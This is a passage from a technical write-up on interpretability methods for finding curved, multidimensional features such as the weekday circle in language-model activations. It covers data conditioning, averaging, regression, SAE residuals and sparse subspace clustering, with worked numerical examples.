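where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\sigma^2$ is the background's variance per direction and $v$ is the feature's. For the whole corpus this is about 13 million tokens. For weekday tokens alone it is 13, so a few dozen should do. More generally, if weekdays make up a share $w$ of the set, the threshold is about $13/w^2$. A set of time words in which one in ten is a weekday would need only 1,300 tokens, so a researcher need not condition on exactly the right words.

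### When the background is uneven

These figures are optimistic because real backgrounds are far from even. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured variance in Pythia-160M, which also has 768 dimensions, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. The first principal component held 5 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, 59 per cent at layer 2 and about 93 per cent from layer 3 to layer 5. In untrained copies of the model, the first component never held much more than 5 per cent, so training creates the imbalance.

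The participation ratio measures how many directions a background effectively fills. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal axis $i$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} .$$

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that the participation ratio (PR) is the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same result. It equals 768 for the even background above, but can't exceed about 1.2 when 93 per cent of the variance is on one axis. For a Gaussian background with a total variance of 50, the squared distance between two activations has a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{2/\mathrm{PR}}$, which is about 5 in the even case and about 130 in a case like Pythia's. The circle adds at most 4 to the squared distance.

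A single dominant direction interferes less with PCA. If it accounted for 93 per cent of the background variance in the weekday example, it would become the first component, and the other 767 directions would each have a variance of about 0.005. The circle would appear clearly in the second and third components.

The circle is harder to find when a few dozen directions have large variance. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 components account for 40 to 90 per cent of the variance in six models with thousands of dimensions. If 30 directions held 60 per cent of the background variance in the weekday example, their average variance would be 1, twice the circle's 0.5. The circle would probably be around the thirtieth component, where few people would look for it. The study used activations from all layers on few-shot prompts,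 and both choices may have affected how concentrated the variance was.

Restricting the data doesn't always solve this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) took last-token activations from one task at a time and measured how much of their variance lay along a direction that separates true statements from false ones. On three tasks, that direction accounted for 0.5 to 1 per cent of the variance, while the perpendicular direction with the most variance accounted for 28 to 36 per cent. On two other tasks, the truth direction accounted for 14 and 17 per cent. PCA without labels would almost certainly have missed the truth direction on the first three tasks, though it might have found it on the other two.

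Rescaling the activations partly helps. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five "rogue" coordinates determined most of the similarity between activations in earlier language models. Removing one of them often changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar, although these coordinates had little influence on the models' behaviour. The paper recommends standardising first, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This works when the excess variance lies in single coordinates, but it can't remove a large direction spread over many coordinates, and it stretches the feature's own shape somewhat.

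Labels are a stronger remedy. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* compared methods on prompts that gave people's birthdays. PCA didn't show the circle of calendar dates, because the circle didn't lie along the directions of greatest variance. The paper's own method showed the circle by looking for a projection in which the distances between activations match the distances between their dates on an ideal circle. But the researcher has to supply the date for each activation and the shape to test.

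### Ways to narrow the data

The simplest conditioned set contains activations for one token in many contexts. The token's embedding is the same every time, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves the variation that the model has added from the context. This suits features such as the sense of an ambiguous word. Activations for "Monday" can't show the weekday circle because they would all sit near the same point on it, but activations for "tomorrow" might, if the model carries the current day forward from earlier text.

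Comparing activations across a class of tokens, such as the seven day names, lets the named value vary too. These tokens are easy to collect from ordinary text, so the result reflects how the model represents weekdays in general. However, the background varies as much as it does anywhere else. A wider class can also reveal unexpected features. For example, collecting all the words for times might reveal a feature for seasons or for parts of the day.

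With a fixed template, the researcher writes one sentence and changes a single word or number in it. This removes most of the background, and a few hundred prompts can be enough. But the feature may look different in other sentences.

Some features are not tied to particular words. For example, every token has a position in its line of text. The researcher can compute this position for each token and group the activations by its value.

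All of these methods require someone to decide what to hold fixed. Another approach avoids that decision by first clustering the activations into regions automatically, then looking for structure within each region. The regions can come from k-means or from a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which models the data as many Gaussian regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses an MFA to split each activation into a region and an offset within it. The risk is that background differences, such as topic, determine the regions. If the clustering scatters weekday tokens by topic, no region will contain enough of them to show a circle.

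### Templates in Llama and Mistral

Bhalla and colleagues found their curved shapes in Llama-3.1-8B by applying PCA to activations from prompts with fixed templates. They always took the 4,096-dimensional activation at layer 19 for the last token of the prompt.

| Property | Template | Prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | "It's {time} on {day}" | 420 | circle |
| Colour | "The hex code {code} is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid |
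| Temperature | "Today it's {number} degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
| Year | "The date is {year}" | 199 | helix |

The colour activations form a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as a further dimension. In the colour and temperature prompts, the last token is always "color" or "outside", so the shapes can't come from the embeddings of different words. The model must have carried the colour or temperature forward from earlier in the sentence. But the day prompts end in the name of the day, so the embeddings of the seven names could already contain part of that circle.

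Engels and colleagues used an even smaller set of 49 prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven durations. At the day token, the circle lay in the top two principal components at many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The strength component had come first in their SAE reconstructions but did not here, probably because a fixed template keeps the strength nearly constant.

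There is some evidence that template results are fragile. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the template activations at layer 8 of Mistral and used it to change which day the model was reasoning about. This worked well at layer 8 but had almost no effect at layer 6. The plane from SAE clustering was slightly less effective at layer 8 but still worked at layer 6. Perhaps the template circle reflected details specific to those 49 prompts at that layer, which the SAE, trained on varied text, had averaged out.

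### Averaging over contexts

If the researcher knows the value of the feature for every activation, averaging can remove much of the background. Suppose the weekday example has $n$ independent contexts for each day. The average for Monday is Monday's point on the circle plus a remnant of background with total variance $50/n$. The expected squared distance between the averages for two days is therefore

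$$\lVert c-c'\rVert^2+\frac{100}{n} .$$

With 1,000 contexts per day, the background adds only 0.1, while the circle adds $4\sin^2(\pi/7)\approx0.75$ between neighbouring days. The circle now dominates distances that it barely affected before. The two contributions are equal at about 133 contexts per day. The calculation depends only on the background's total variance, so it also holds when the background varies more in some directions than in others, although what remains of the background will lie mostly along those directions.

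Templates need far fewer contexts because their background varies less. Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts, with each day appearing in seven of them. In ordinary text, averages over seven contexts would still differ by about 14 from background alone. To reduce this difference to 0.1, the template would have to cut the background's total variance from 50 to 0.35.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B templated questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged those with the same correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop in calendar order. They drew a smooth curve through the averages and did the same for the probabilities the model gave each day as its answer. Distances along the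 two curves had a correlation of 0.99.

Some of that agreement arises because both curves join the days in the same order by construction. Straight-line distances between the averaged activations are more informative because they don't assume any order. Their correlation with distances along the curve of answers was 0.89 for days but only 0.53 for months.

Averaging removes background only if it is unrelated to the label. If Fridays come up more often in texts about parties, the average activation for Friday will also partly represent parties. Averaging also removes real variation within a label, such as the difference between early Tuesday and late Tuesday.

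### Position within a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used averaging to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line, a feature that no word names. The model can predict when a line of fixed-width text is about to end, which requires this count. The researchers rewrapped varied prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, then averaged the layer 2 activations over all tokens with the same character count to get 150 vectors.

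Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. Within that subspace, the averages lay in order of count along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, had an $R^2$ of 0.985, which could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

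The six components explain 95 per cent of the variance between averages. They would explain much less of the variance between individual activations, which also contain the background that the averaging removed. Some of the differences between the averages for high and low counts may also come from line width, because the model represents width too and a count of 140 can occur only in text with very wide lines.

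HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reproduced part of the result on open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, though its account differs from Anthropic's in places. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks, so it is worth checking that a model can do the task before looking for the feature.

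Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without help from learned features and made little progress. In hindsight, they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They worked out what to average over, and found the curve, only after they saw from the features of a network similar to an SAE that the model tracks the character count. The curve is one of the best examples of what conditioned activations can reveal, but they needed an unsupervised method to choose the condition.

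### Labelled concept subspaces

The same approach can be extended to concepts with many values and no obvious shape, such as animals or countries. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) models such a concept as an affine subspace, a set of points $\{Lq+b\}$ where the columns of $L$ are directions, $q$ is a position along them and $b$ shifts the subspace away from the origin. With a conditioned set, $b$ can be the mean of the activations and $L$ can come from PCA. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares five methods that use the labels directly. It excludes PCA because PCA may find an interpretable subspace that isn't the one for the concept in question.

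In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways to find these subspaces. For each value of six concepts, they had GPT-5 write 100 sentences ending in that value, then removed the last word. The activations therefore come from the point where the model is about to produce "Egypt" or "Tuesday", and their geometry may differ from that of activations taken just after the model has read the word. To score a subspace, they drew random points from it, moved the model's activations towards them, and had another model judge the resulting text. Scores go up to 2, and a high score means that the text was fluent, followed the instructions, mentioned the concept and covered many of its values.

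The scores for days of the week were:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on the conditioned set | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| MFA region fitted to general text | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Directions of the best SAE latents | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| One direction (difference of means) | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

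PCA on a conditioned set did well on all four models. The MFA, which had to find its regions in general text, did worse on every model and failed almost completely on Llama. This suggests that choosing the data by hand is still more reliable than grouping activations automatically first, at least when the researcher knows what to look for.

The comparison with SAE latents is less fair, because the SAE subspace had no offset. Appapogu and colleagues found that much of the affine methods' advantage came from the offset. On Gemma-3-1B, averaged over all six concepts, random points around the concept's mean scored 1.39 with no subspace, while the affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59. On the other three models, the mean alone did substantially worse. The number of dimensions also made little difference to the affine methods' scores. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the method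 has found the right directions, and almost no evidence of how many dimensions the feature has.

A researcher has to guess the concept, but an incomplete list of examples can be enough. Appapogu and colleagues left some animals out of the data, and text steered with the PCA subspace on Gemma-3-1B still mentioned an average of 64 animals that the data didn't include.

### What a conditioned set hides

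A feature that is constant across a set of activations can't be found by comparing them. If every sentence is in English, the language feature adds the same vector to every activation, and subtracting the mean removes it. A fixed template holds nearly everything the model represents about the sentence constant. Someone who studied only the prompt "It's {time} on {day}" could learn a lot about how the model represents days and times, but nothing about how it represents tense or tone.

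The choice also affects the shape that appears. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis* gave models the same facts followed by different questions, such as who did something first or who was born in spring, and the best-fitting shape for the dates changed with the question. One template therefore shows how the model arranges the dates for one purpose, and finding the stable parts of the arrangement requires several templates. Conditioning can also create structure that isn't a feature of the model, so any shape needs testing on other data.

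Gurnee and colleagues say that studying the geometry directly also takes a lot of researcher time. It is straightforward for known continuous variables, but hard to do correctly for concepts that are difficult to quantify. Character count is a very convenient variable because a short program can label every token, but no such program exists for how sincere a sentence is.

Wider sets reduce the guessing. The $13/w^2$ estimate suggests that extra data can compensate for a fairly low share of relevant tokens, but it assumes an even background. In a real model, a set wide enough to contain unexpected features will also contain dozens of background directions with more variance than any of those features, and more data won't change that ranking. The researcher then has to remove some of the background before clustering, by regressing out known properties or using an SAE.

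## Subtracting the part already explained

Subtracting an estimate $\hat b$ of the background before clustering works best when $\hat b$ is close to the real background and contains none of the feature being looked for. These requirements conflict because a method that estimates the whole activation well also captures the feature, so subtracting the estimate removes the feature too. The estimate can come from labels for the text, from an SAE's full reconstruction, or from only the SAE latents that seem unrelated to the feature.

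### Regressing out known variables

If the researcher can list the properties that shape the background, ordinary regression can remove them. Engels and colleagues call this explanation via regression. They choose functions $g_j(t)$ of the text $t$, such as one that equals 1 if a prompt starts from Monday and 0 otherwise. They then find the constant $c$ and vectors $w_j$ for which

$$\hat b(t)=c+\sum_j g_j(t)\,w_j$$

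comes closest to the activations in squared error. The share of variance that this fit explains, $r^2$, measures how much of the activations the listed properties account for. Everything else stays in $h-\hat b$.

Engels and colleagues used this method to find out how Mistral 7B represents the answer to prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The model computes the answer at the last token, in the later layers. Plain PCA of the activations there showed no circle or line for the answer. At layer 25, they fitted 14 functions, one for each start day and one for each number of days, and subtracted the fit. The answers then formed a very clear circle in the top two principal components of what remained. Mistral answered only 31 of the 49 questions correctly, but 13 of its 18 mistakes were one day early, which may be why the correct answers still form such a clear circle.

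The method worked so cleanly partly because the prompts cover every combination of start day and duration. On such a grid, the regression amounts to subtracting averages. If $h_{\alpha\beta}$ is the activation for start day $\alpha$ and duration $\beta$, what remains is

$$h_{\alpha\beta}-\bar h_{\alpha\cdot}-\bar h_{\cdot\beta}+\bar h ,$$

where $\bar h_{\alpha\cdot}$ is the average over durations, $\bar h_{\cdot\beta}$ the average over start days and $\bar h$ the average over all 49 prompts. From any start day, the seven durations lead to all seven answers, and seven evenly spaced points on a circle average to its centre. The same is true of the seven start days for any duration. The averages therefore contain none of the answer's circle, and subtracting them leaves it whole.

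Ordinary text has no such balance. If the listed properties partly predict the feature being sought, the regression also removes the predictable part of that feature. In the extreme case, regressing on the current token's identity removes the weekday circle and leaves only variation within each day.

Small samples are another problem, because adding any property raises $r^2$ a little. Engels and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads, which move information between tokens, to see whether the heads already represented the answer. For one head at layer 18, the start day and duration explained 95 per cent of the variance, and adding the answer raised this to 96 per cent. For another at layer 28, adding the answer raised the share from 39 to 73 per cent. With 49 prompts, adding seven unrelated categories would explain about a sixth of the remaining variance by chance. That would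 raise the first head from 95 to 96 per cent and the second from 39 to 49 per cent. Only the second head's increase is larger than chance would produce, so only that head gives any evidence of the answer.

Researchers can also use regression to look for properties they haven't listed. After each fit, Engels and colleagues drew a seven-by-seven grid of start days and durations, and coloured each cell by the top three principal components of what the fit had left unexplained. Stripes along the rows or columns indicated the start day or the duration, and diagonal stripes indicated the answer. The researchers then added a function for the pattern they saw and fitted again. This works well with two inputs, but nobody could draw such a grid for ordinary text.

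### Subtracting the whole SAE reconstruction

An SAE estimates the background without labels. The simplest choice is to subtract its whole reconstruction and cluster the SAE residual, $h-\hat h$. But an SAE that tiles the circle we want to find also reconstructs it, so the subtraction removes the circle along with the background.

Suppose an SAE has eight latents evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Suppose also that it reconstructs each point on the straight line between the two nearest latents, at the point's original angle. The reconstructions then form an octagon inside the circle. The gap between the two is zero at each latent and largest halfway between neighbours, where it is

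$$1-\cos(\pi/8)\approx0.076 .$$

On one trip around the circle, the gap opens and closes eight times. A plot of the leftover would show a small flower with eight petals, which someone could easily mistake for a new feature with eight parts. The number eight comes from the SAE, not the model. Repeating the subtraction with an SAE of a different size would check this, because the number of petals should change.

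In practice, the flower would probably be too faint to see, because it has about 0.3 per cent of the circle's variance. Suppose the SAE also leaves a fifth of the background, spread evenly, in the earlier example of a weekday circle in 768 dimensions. The leftover background would then have about eight times the flower's variance in each direction. With $n$ latents the largest gap is roughly $\pi^2/2n^2$, so doubling the number of latents cuts it to a quarter.

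An SAE that activates only the nearest latent leaves more behind, up to $\sin(\pi/8)\approx0.38$ of the radius and about 5 per cent of the variance. The leftover is a set of short line segments that cross at the centre, so it doesn't look like a circle either.

A faint copy of the real circle can also survive, because SAEs tend to make their latents too weak. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) derives this shrinkage for an idealised SAE with perpendicular latents and an $\ell_1$ penalty of weight $\lambda$. A feature of strength $a$ along one latent is reconstructed with strength $\max(a-\lambda/2,\,0)$, so the residual keeps up to $\lambda/2$ of it. Newer designs shrink latents less, but *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs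 for Google's Gemma 2 models, were still about 10 per cent shorter than the activations.

If the octagon also shrank by 10 per cent, the residual would have between 0.10 and 0.17 of the original radius, with every point still at its original angle. A researcher would see a small, wavy circle of weekdays and might wrongly conclude that the SAE had missed the feature. The same shrinkage would also leave a tenth of every other reconstructed feature in the residual, so the circle would be no easier to pick out from those features than before.

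Clustering the residual is therefore only suitable for finding what the SAE missed. It can't show whether clustering the activations would have found a feature the SAE did learn.

### Keeping the latents of the sought feature

To keep a feature that the SAE has learned, the researcher can subtract every latent except those in a group $C$ that belongs to the feature. This leaves

$$h-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{i\notin C}z_i\,d_i=\sum_{i\in C}z_i\,d_i+(h-\hat h).$$

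The sum on the right is the reconstruction that Engels and colleagues plotted after clustering latents. The only difference is the added SAE residual, which restores any part of the feature that the encoder dropped but also adds all the background that the SAE did not reconstruct.

The gain can still be large. If an SAE removes four fifths of the background's variance in the 768-dimensional example, the background's variance per direction falls from 0.065 to 0.013, while the circle's stays at 0.5. The number of activations PCA needs is proportional to the square of the background's variance, so it falls by a factor of 25. If one token in 1,000 is a weekday, PCA on the whole corpus needs about 520,000 activations instead of 13 million. The benefit may be greater when a few dozen directions dominate the background, because reconstructing those directions greatly reduces the squared error that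 the SAE is trained to minimise.

But the researcher now has to know which latents belong to the feature, and finding them is the problem latent clustering was meant to solve. It makes sense to include doubtful latents, because an unrelated latent in $C$ only leaves a little extra background, while a missing latent removes part of the feature. For example, if seven latents each cover one day and $C$ leaves out Thursday's, the subtraction moves the Thursday tokens to the centre of the circle and leaves the other six days in place.

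Dilution makes it harder to assemble a complete group. Latents that respond to a mixture of properties, which Bhalla and colleagues warn about, also make it harder. Subtracting such a latent removes part of the feature, but keeping it retains background.

### Possible ways around naming the latents

A researcher may be able to protect the feature without identifying its latents one by one. The following are proposals, not tested methods.

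One is to subtract only latents that are also active outside the conditioned set. For each latent, the researcher would compare how often it is active on the chosen tokens with how often it is active elsewhere:

$$\rho_i=\frac{P(z_i>0\mid\text{inside the set})}{P(z_i>0\mid\text{outside the set})} .$$

Latents for grammar or topic should have a ratio near 1, and latents for weekdays a much higher one. Subtracting the latents with low ratios would remove much of the common background without anyone deciding in advance what the other latents represent. This method would fail for a latent that helps represent the feature but is also active on other text. For example, a latent for numbers ending in 7 might help represent years but also be active on prices and page numbers. The method would also fail for a property that every token has, such as its position in a line, because there would be no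 tokens outside the set.

Another possibility is to train the SAE on text without the chosen tokens. An SAE trained without the names of days is less likely to tile the weekday plane, although words such as "weekend" and "yesterday" could still lead it to learn part of the plane. This requires training a new SAE for every search. A variant that needs less compute is to use an existing SAE with few latents, since small SAEs mostly learn common features and may not learn a rarer one.

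The researcher could also combine regression with an SAE by first regressing out known properties, then subtracting only the latents that still predict what remains in text outside the set. Any of these methods needs a test on a feature with a known shape. A reasonable test would be to hide the weekday labels, run the subtraction and check whether the circle is still recovered intact.

### What SAE residuals contain

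Residuals are large enough to hold a lot of undiscovered structure. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. The usefulness of clustering this remainder depends on how much of it consists of features and how much is noise or distortion from the SAE itself.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the early tokens of each, which SAEs find easier to reconstruct. This gave about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of them they fitted a linear map from the activation to the residual,

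$$h-\hat h\approx Bh+c,$$

and then tested the map on the rest.

The prediction's average $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs, and was lower for SAEs with more latents or more of them active at once. A separate linear prediction of the residual's squared length had an $R^2$ of 70 to 95 per cent. The map's predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so it was not just undoing the shrinkage. Engels, Smith and Tegmark summarise this as about half of the error vector being predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that the figure is an average of the $R^2$ of separate coordinates, whose variances differ, so it isn't necessarily half of the total variance.

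The part that the map predicts, which they call linear error, shrinks as SAEs grow. The rest, nonlinear error, hardly changes. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active latents, they fitted the total unexplained share of variance as $0.186+2.708\,W^{-0.317}$, where $W$ is the number of latents. Nonlinear error stayed near 0.122. Those two figures give the following breakdown, in per cent of the activations' variance:

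| Latents | Total unexplained | Linear error that more latents would remove | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 131,072 | 25.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| No limit | 18.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

The last row extends the fitted curve well beyond any measured SAE. It also applies only to SAEs of this sparsity, and other ways of breaking up activations might leave less unexplained.

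To explain the pattern, they model the error of an SAE that has learned the $m$ most common features as

$$h-\hat h=\text{dense part}+\text{introduced error}+\sum_{i>m}f_i\,w_i .$$

The sum covers features too rare for the SAE to have learned. The dense part is anything in the activation that no small set of directions can represent, and the introduced error is error that the SAE itself adds. They suggest that linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense part, and that nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

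They checked this on artificial data for which they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, passed them through the SAE again with some latents switched off, and added noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to the reconstructions. The same check failed on sums of random vectors, so the method seems to depend on some structure that real SAE directions have.

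They also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear error from an SAE with about 16,000 latents. The SAE trained on linear error left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These fairly small differences are a reason to look in the linear error first, but not evidence that the nonlinear error has no features.

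One could therefore cluster the predicted error $Bh+c$ instead of the whole residual. A linear map turns a circle into an ellipse at worst, so a missed circle would still lie in a plane. But the predicted error can also contain traces of features the SAE has learned. In the octagon example, the best linear prediction of the eight-petalled flower is a circle with about 5 per cent of the original radius.

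### Which multidimensional features stay behind

A feature with many dimensions is more likely than a circle to end up in the residual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* compares a property on a single direction with one that varies equally in all directions of a large subspace. With perpendicular latents, the SAE recovers the first property with some shrinkage, but the second has only a small component along each latent. If a vector of length 1 has 100 equally important dimensions, its typical component is 0.1, and an $\ell_1$ penalty that subtracts 0.15 from each will remove most of the vector. An SAE that allows only a few active latents also loses most of it, because representing the vector takes many latents.

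A real SAE could learn extra directions within the subspace, but adding them reduces the error slowly. Dalili and Mahdavi examined a feature for time in GPT-2 whose reconstructions needed ten dimensions to capture 90 per cent of their variance. When they approximated each reconstruction with the single best of $N$ latents, the largest relative error fell slowly as $N$ grew. So the tiling trap is most complete for circles and other simple curves, and subtracting the whole reconstruction may leave a usable part of a larger feature.

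The dense part of the error might include such features, but it could also be close to noise. Shi and colleagues cite a control in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian data. The reconstruction error hardly fell as the SAEs grew, with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 activations. A dense part that resembled Gaussian noise would therefore remain at any practical SAE size, and clustering it would find no features.

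The choice of text also affects the residual. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents of an optimal SAE must satisfy, including limits on which features it can leave out. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but failed them more as the data became less similar to it. Templated prompts are very unlike ordinary web text, so structure in their residual may mean only that the SAE works poorly on them. Looking for the same structure in ordinary text helps check for this.

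Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that the tokens with large errors under a small SAE mostly had large errors under bigger ones too. This could help with choosing a conditioned set, since a small SAE would already show which kinds of token have the most left to explain.

The size of a leftover is a poor guide to its importance. In the same study, adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size. But *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE whose reconstructions can give better predictions than the original activations, which suggests that some of what it leaves out makes predictions worse. The paper splits the residual into two perpendicular parts and adds each back separately to see which one matters. In contrast, Shi and colleagues found that swapping a component with only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept's variance put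 the new concept among the model's top five outputs on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

### Rare features and common curves

Multidimensional features may themselves cause an SAE to miss other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat training as a decision about how to divide $N$ latents between features. Each feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and giving it $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $L_i(n_i)$. The best division minimises

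$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i n_i=N .$$

If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and an SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features. But each additional latent on a curved feature can reduce the loss a little more. If the curved feature is common enough, its hundredth latent may reduce the total loss by more than the first latent on a rare feature.

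They work out when this becomes serious. Suppose frequencies fall as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best division, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, this falls so steeply that the few most common features take a fixed share of the latents, however many latents the SAE has. The number of features with any latents grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. A single curved feature can cause this problem. In a simulation with $\alpha=0.5$, where only the most common feature was a curve whose loss fell very slowly, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

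Calendar circles probably don't have this effect. The extra $\ell_1$ penalty for a circle falls roughly as $1/n^2$, so $\beta$ is about 2, well above 0.5. For a curved feature with $D$ intrinsic dimensions, the same reasoning gives about $2/D$, which is below 0.5 only when $D$ is more than 4. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that some artificial shapes could absorb thousands of latents before the loss levelled off. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. The cone-shaped weekday feature in GPT-2 varies in this way.

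They leave open whether real SAEs waste latents like this, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a model's features. Dorrell's analysis suggests that tiling would continue as an SAE gets wider, until every direction in the data had its own latent. But even without this waste, a plane for a rare technical property may have no latents. Subtracting the whole reconstruction would then remove much of the common background and leave the plane almost unchanged.

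*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) also starts from an SAE's errors. It trains a second SAE on the first one's errors in a specialised domain and adds the two reconstructions together. The second SAE could still split any circle in those errors across several latents. Clustering the errors directly would avoid that, provided the conditioned set contained enough examples of the rare feature.

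## Running the subspace clustering and what it costs

Once conditioning and subtraction have removed most of the background, each activation should lie near the subspace of some feature, and subspace clustering can sort the activations into groups. For example, the activations for time words might lie near two planes, one for weekdays and another for months. Sparse subspace clustering groups activations by linking those that help to reconstruct one another. K-subspaces, an older method that needs less compute, fits the subspaces directly.

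### Linking points through sparse combinations

If a plane contains enough points, any one of them is a weighted sum of two others. A sum that uses points outside the plane will usually need more of them. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore write each point as a weighted sum of as few other points as possible, and treat the points used as likely members of its group.

Finding the smallest possible number of points is intractable in general, so they minimise the sum of the absolute weights instead. Let the columns of $X$ be the $N$ prepared activations. The problem is then

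$$\min_C\ \lVert C\rVert_1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert X-XC\rVert_F^2\quad\text{with}\quad C_{ii}=0 .$$

Column $i$ of $C$ holds the weights that rebuild activation $i$. The first term sums the absolute values of the weights. The second is the remaining squared error, which allows for noise, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. The condition $C_{ii}=0$ stops the solver from rebuilding a point from itself. An optional term absorbs large errors in a few coordinates, which might help with the rogue coordinates that some models have.

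The weights then give an affinity matrix,

$$W=|C|+|C|^\top ,$$

which links two points if either helps to rebuild the other. The signs don't matter, because a vector and its negative lie in the same subspace. Spectral clustering, the method that Engels and colleagues used on GPT-2's latents, then divides this graph into groups.

Elhamifar and Vidal prove that without noise, the links never connect points in different groups if the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. When the subspaces are not independent, success depends on the angles between them and on how well the points spread out within each one. Bhalla and colleagues note that their definition of capture, in which one small group of latents rebuilds every value of a feature, is closely related to this condition.

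### Six points from two planes

Take three points from each of two planes in four dimensions:

| First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|
| $p_1=(4,0,0,0)$ | $q_1=(4,0,1,0)$ |
| $p_2=(0,4,0,0)$ | $q_2=(0,4,0,1)$ |
| $p_3=(4,4,0,0)$ | $q_3=(4,4,1,1)$ |

The planes are only about 14 degrees apart. The nearest point to $p_1$ is $q_1$, at a distance of 1, while every other point is at least 4 away. Grouping by distance would give three pairs, with one point from each plane in every pair.

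The sparse combinations separate the two planes correctly. Within the first plane, $p_1=p_3-p_2$, $p_2=p_3-p_1$ and $p_3=p_1+p_2$. If a combination also used points from the second plane, their last two coordinates would have to cancel. This happens only for multiples of $q_1+q_2-q_3$, which is zero, so including these points would add weight without changing the sum. The same argument applies to the second plane. The affinity matrix therefore has a 2 for every pair of points in the same plane and a 0 for every pair in different planes.

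This is the exact solution, which allows no error. With a finite $\lambda$, the solver can also use $q_1$ as a cheap approximation to $p_1$. Solving the problem for $p_1$ gives these total weights:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on the wrong plane | Weight on the right plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.95 |

At $\lambda=1$ the method more or less groups by distance, while at $\lambda=50$ the wrong link is too weak to affect spectral clustering.

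### Groups that miss the origin

The formula assumes that every subspace passes through the origin, but a feature's plane may be shifted away from it. Elhamifar and Vidal handle this by requiring each column of $C$ to add up to 1. A point in a shifted plane is then a combination of three other points in that plane, rather than two. Their example is the lines $x=-1$ and $x=+1$ in a plane. Each line, together with the origin, spans the whole plane, so the original method can't tell them apart.

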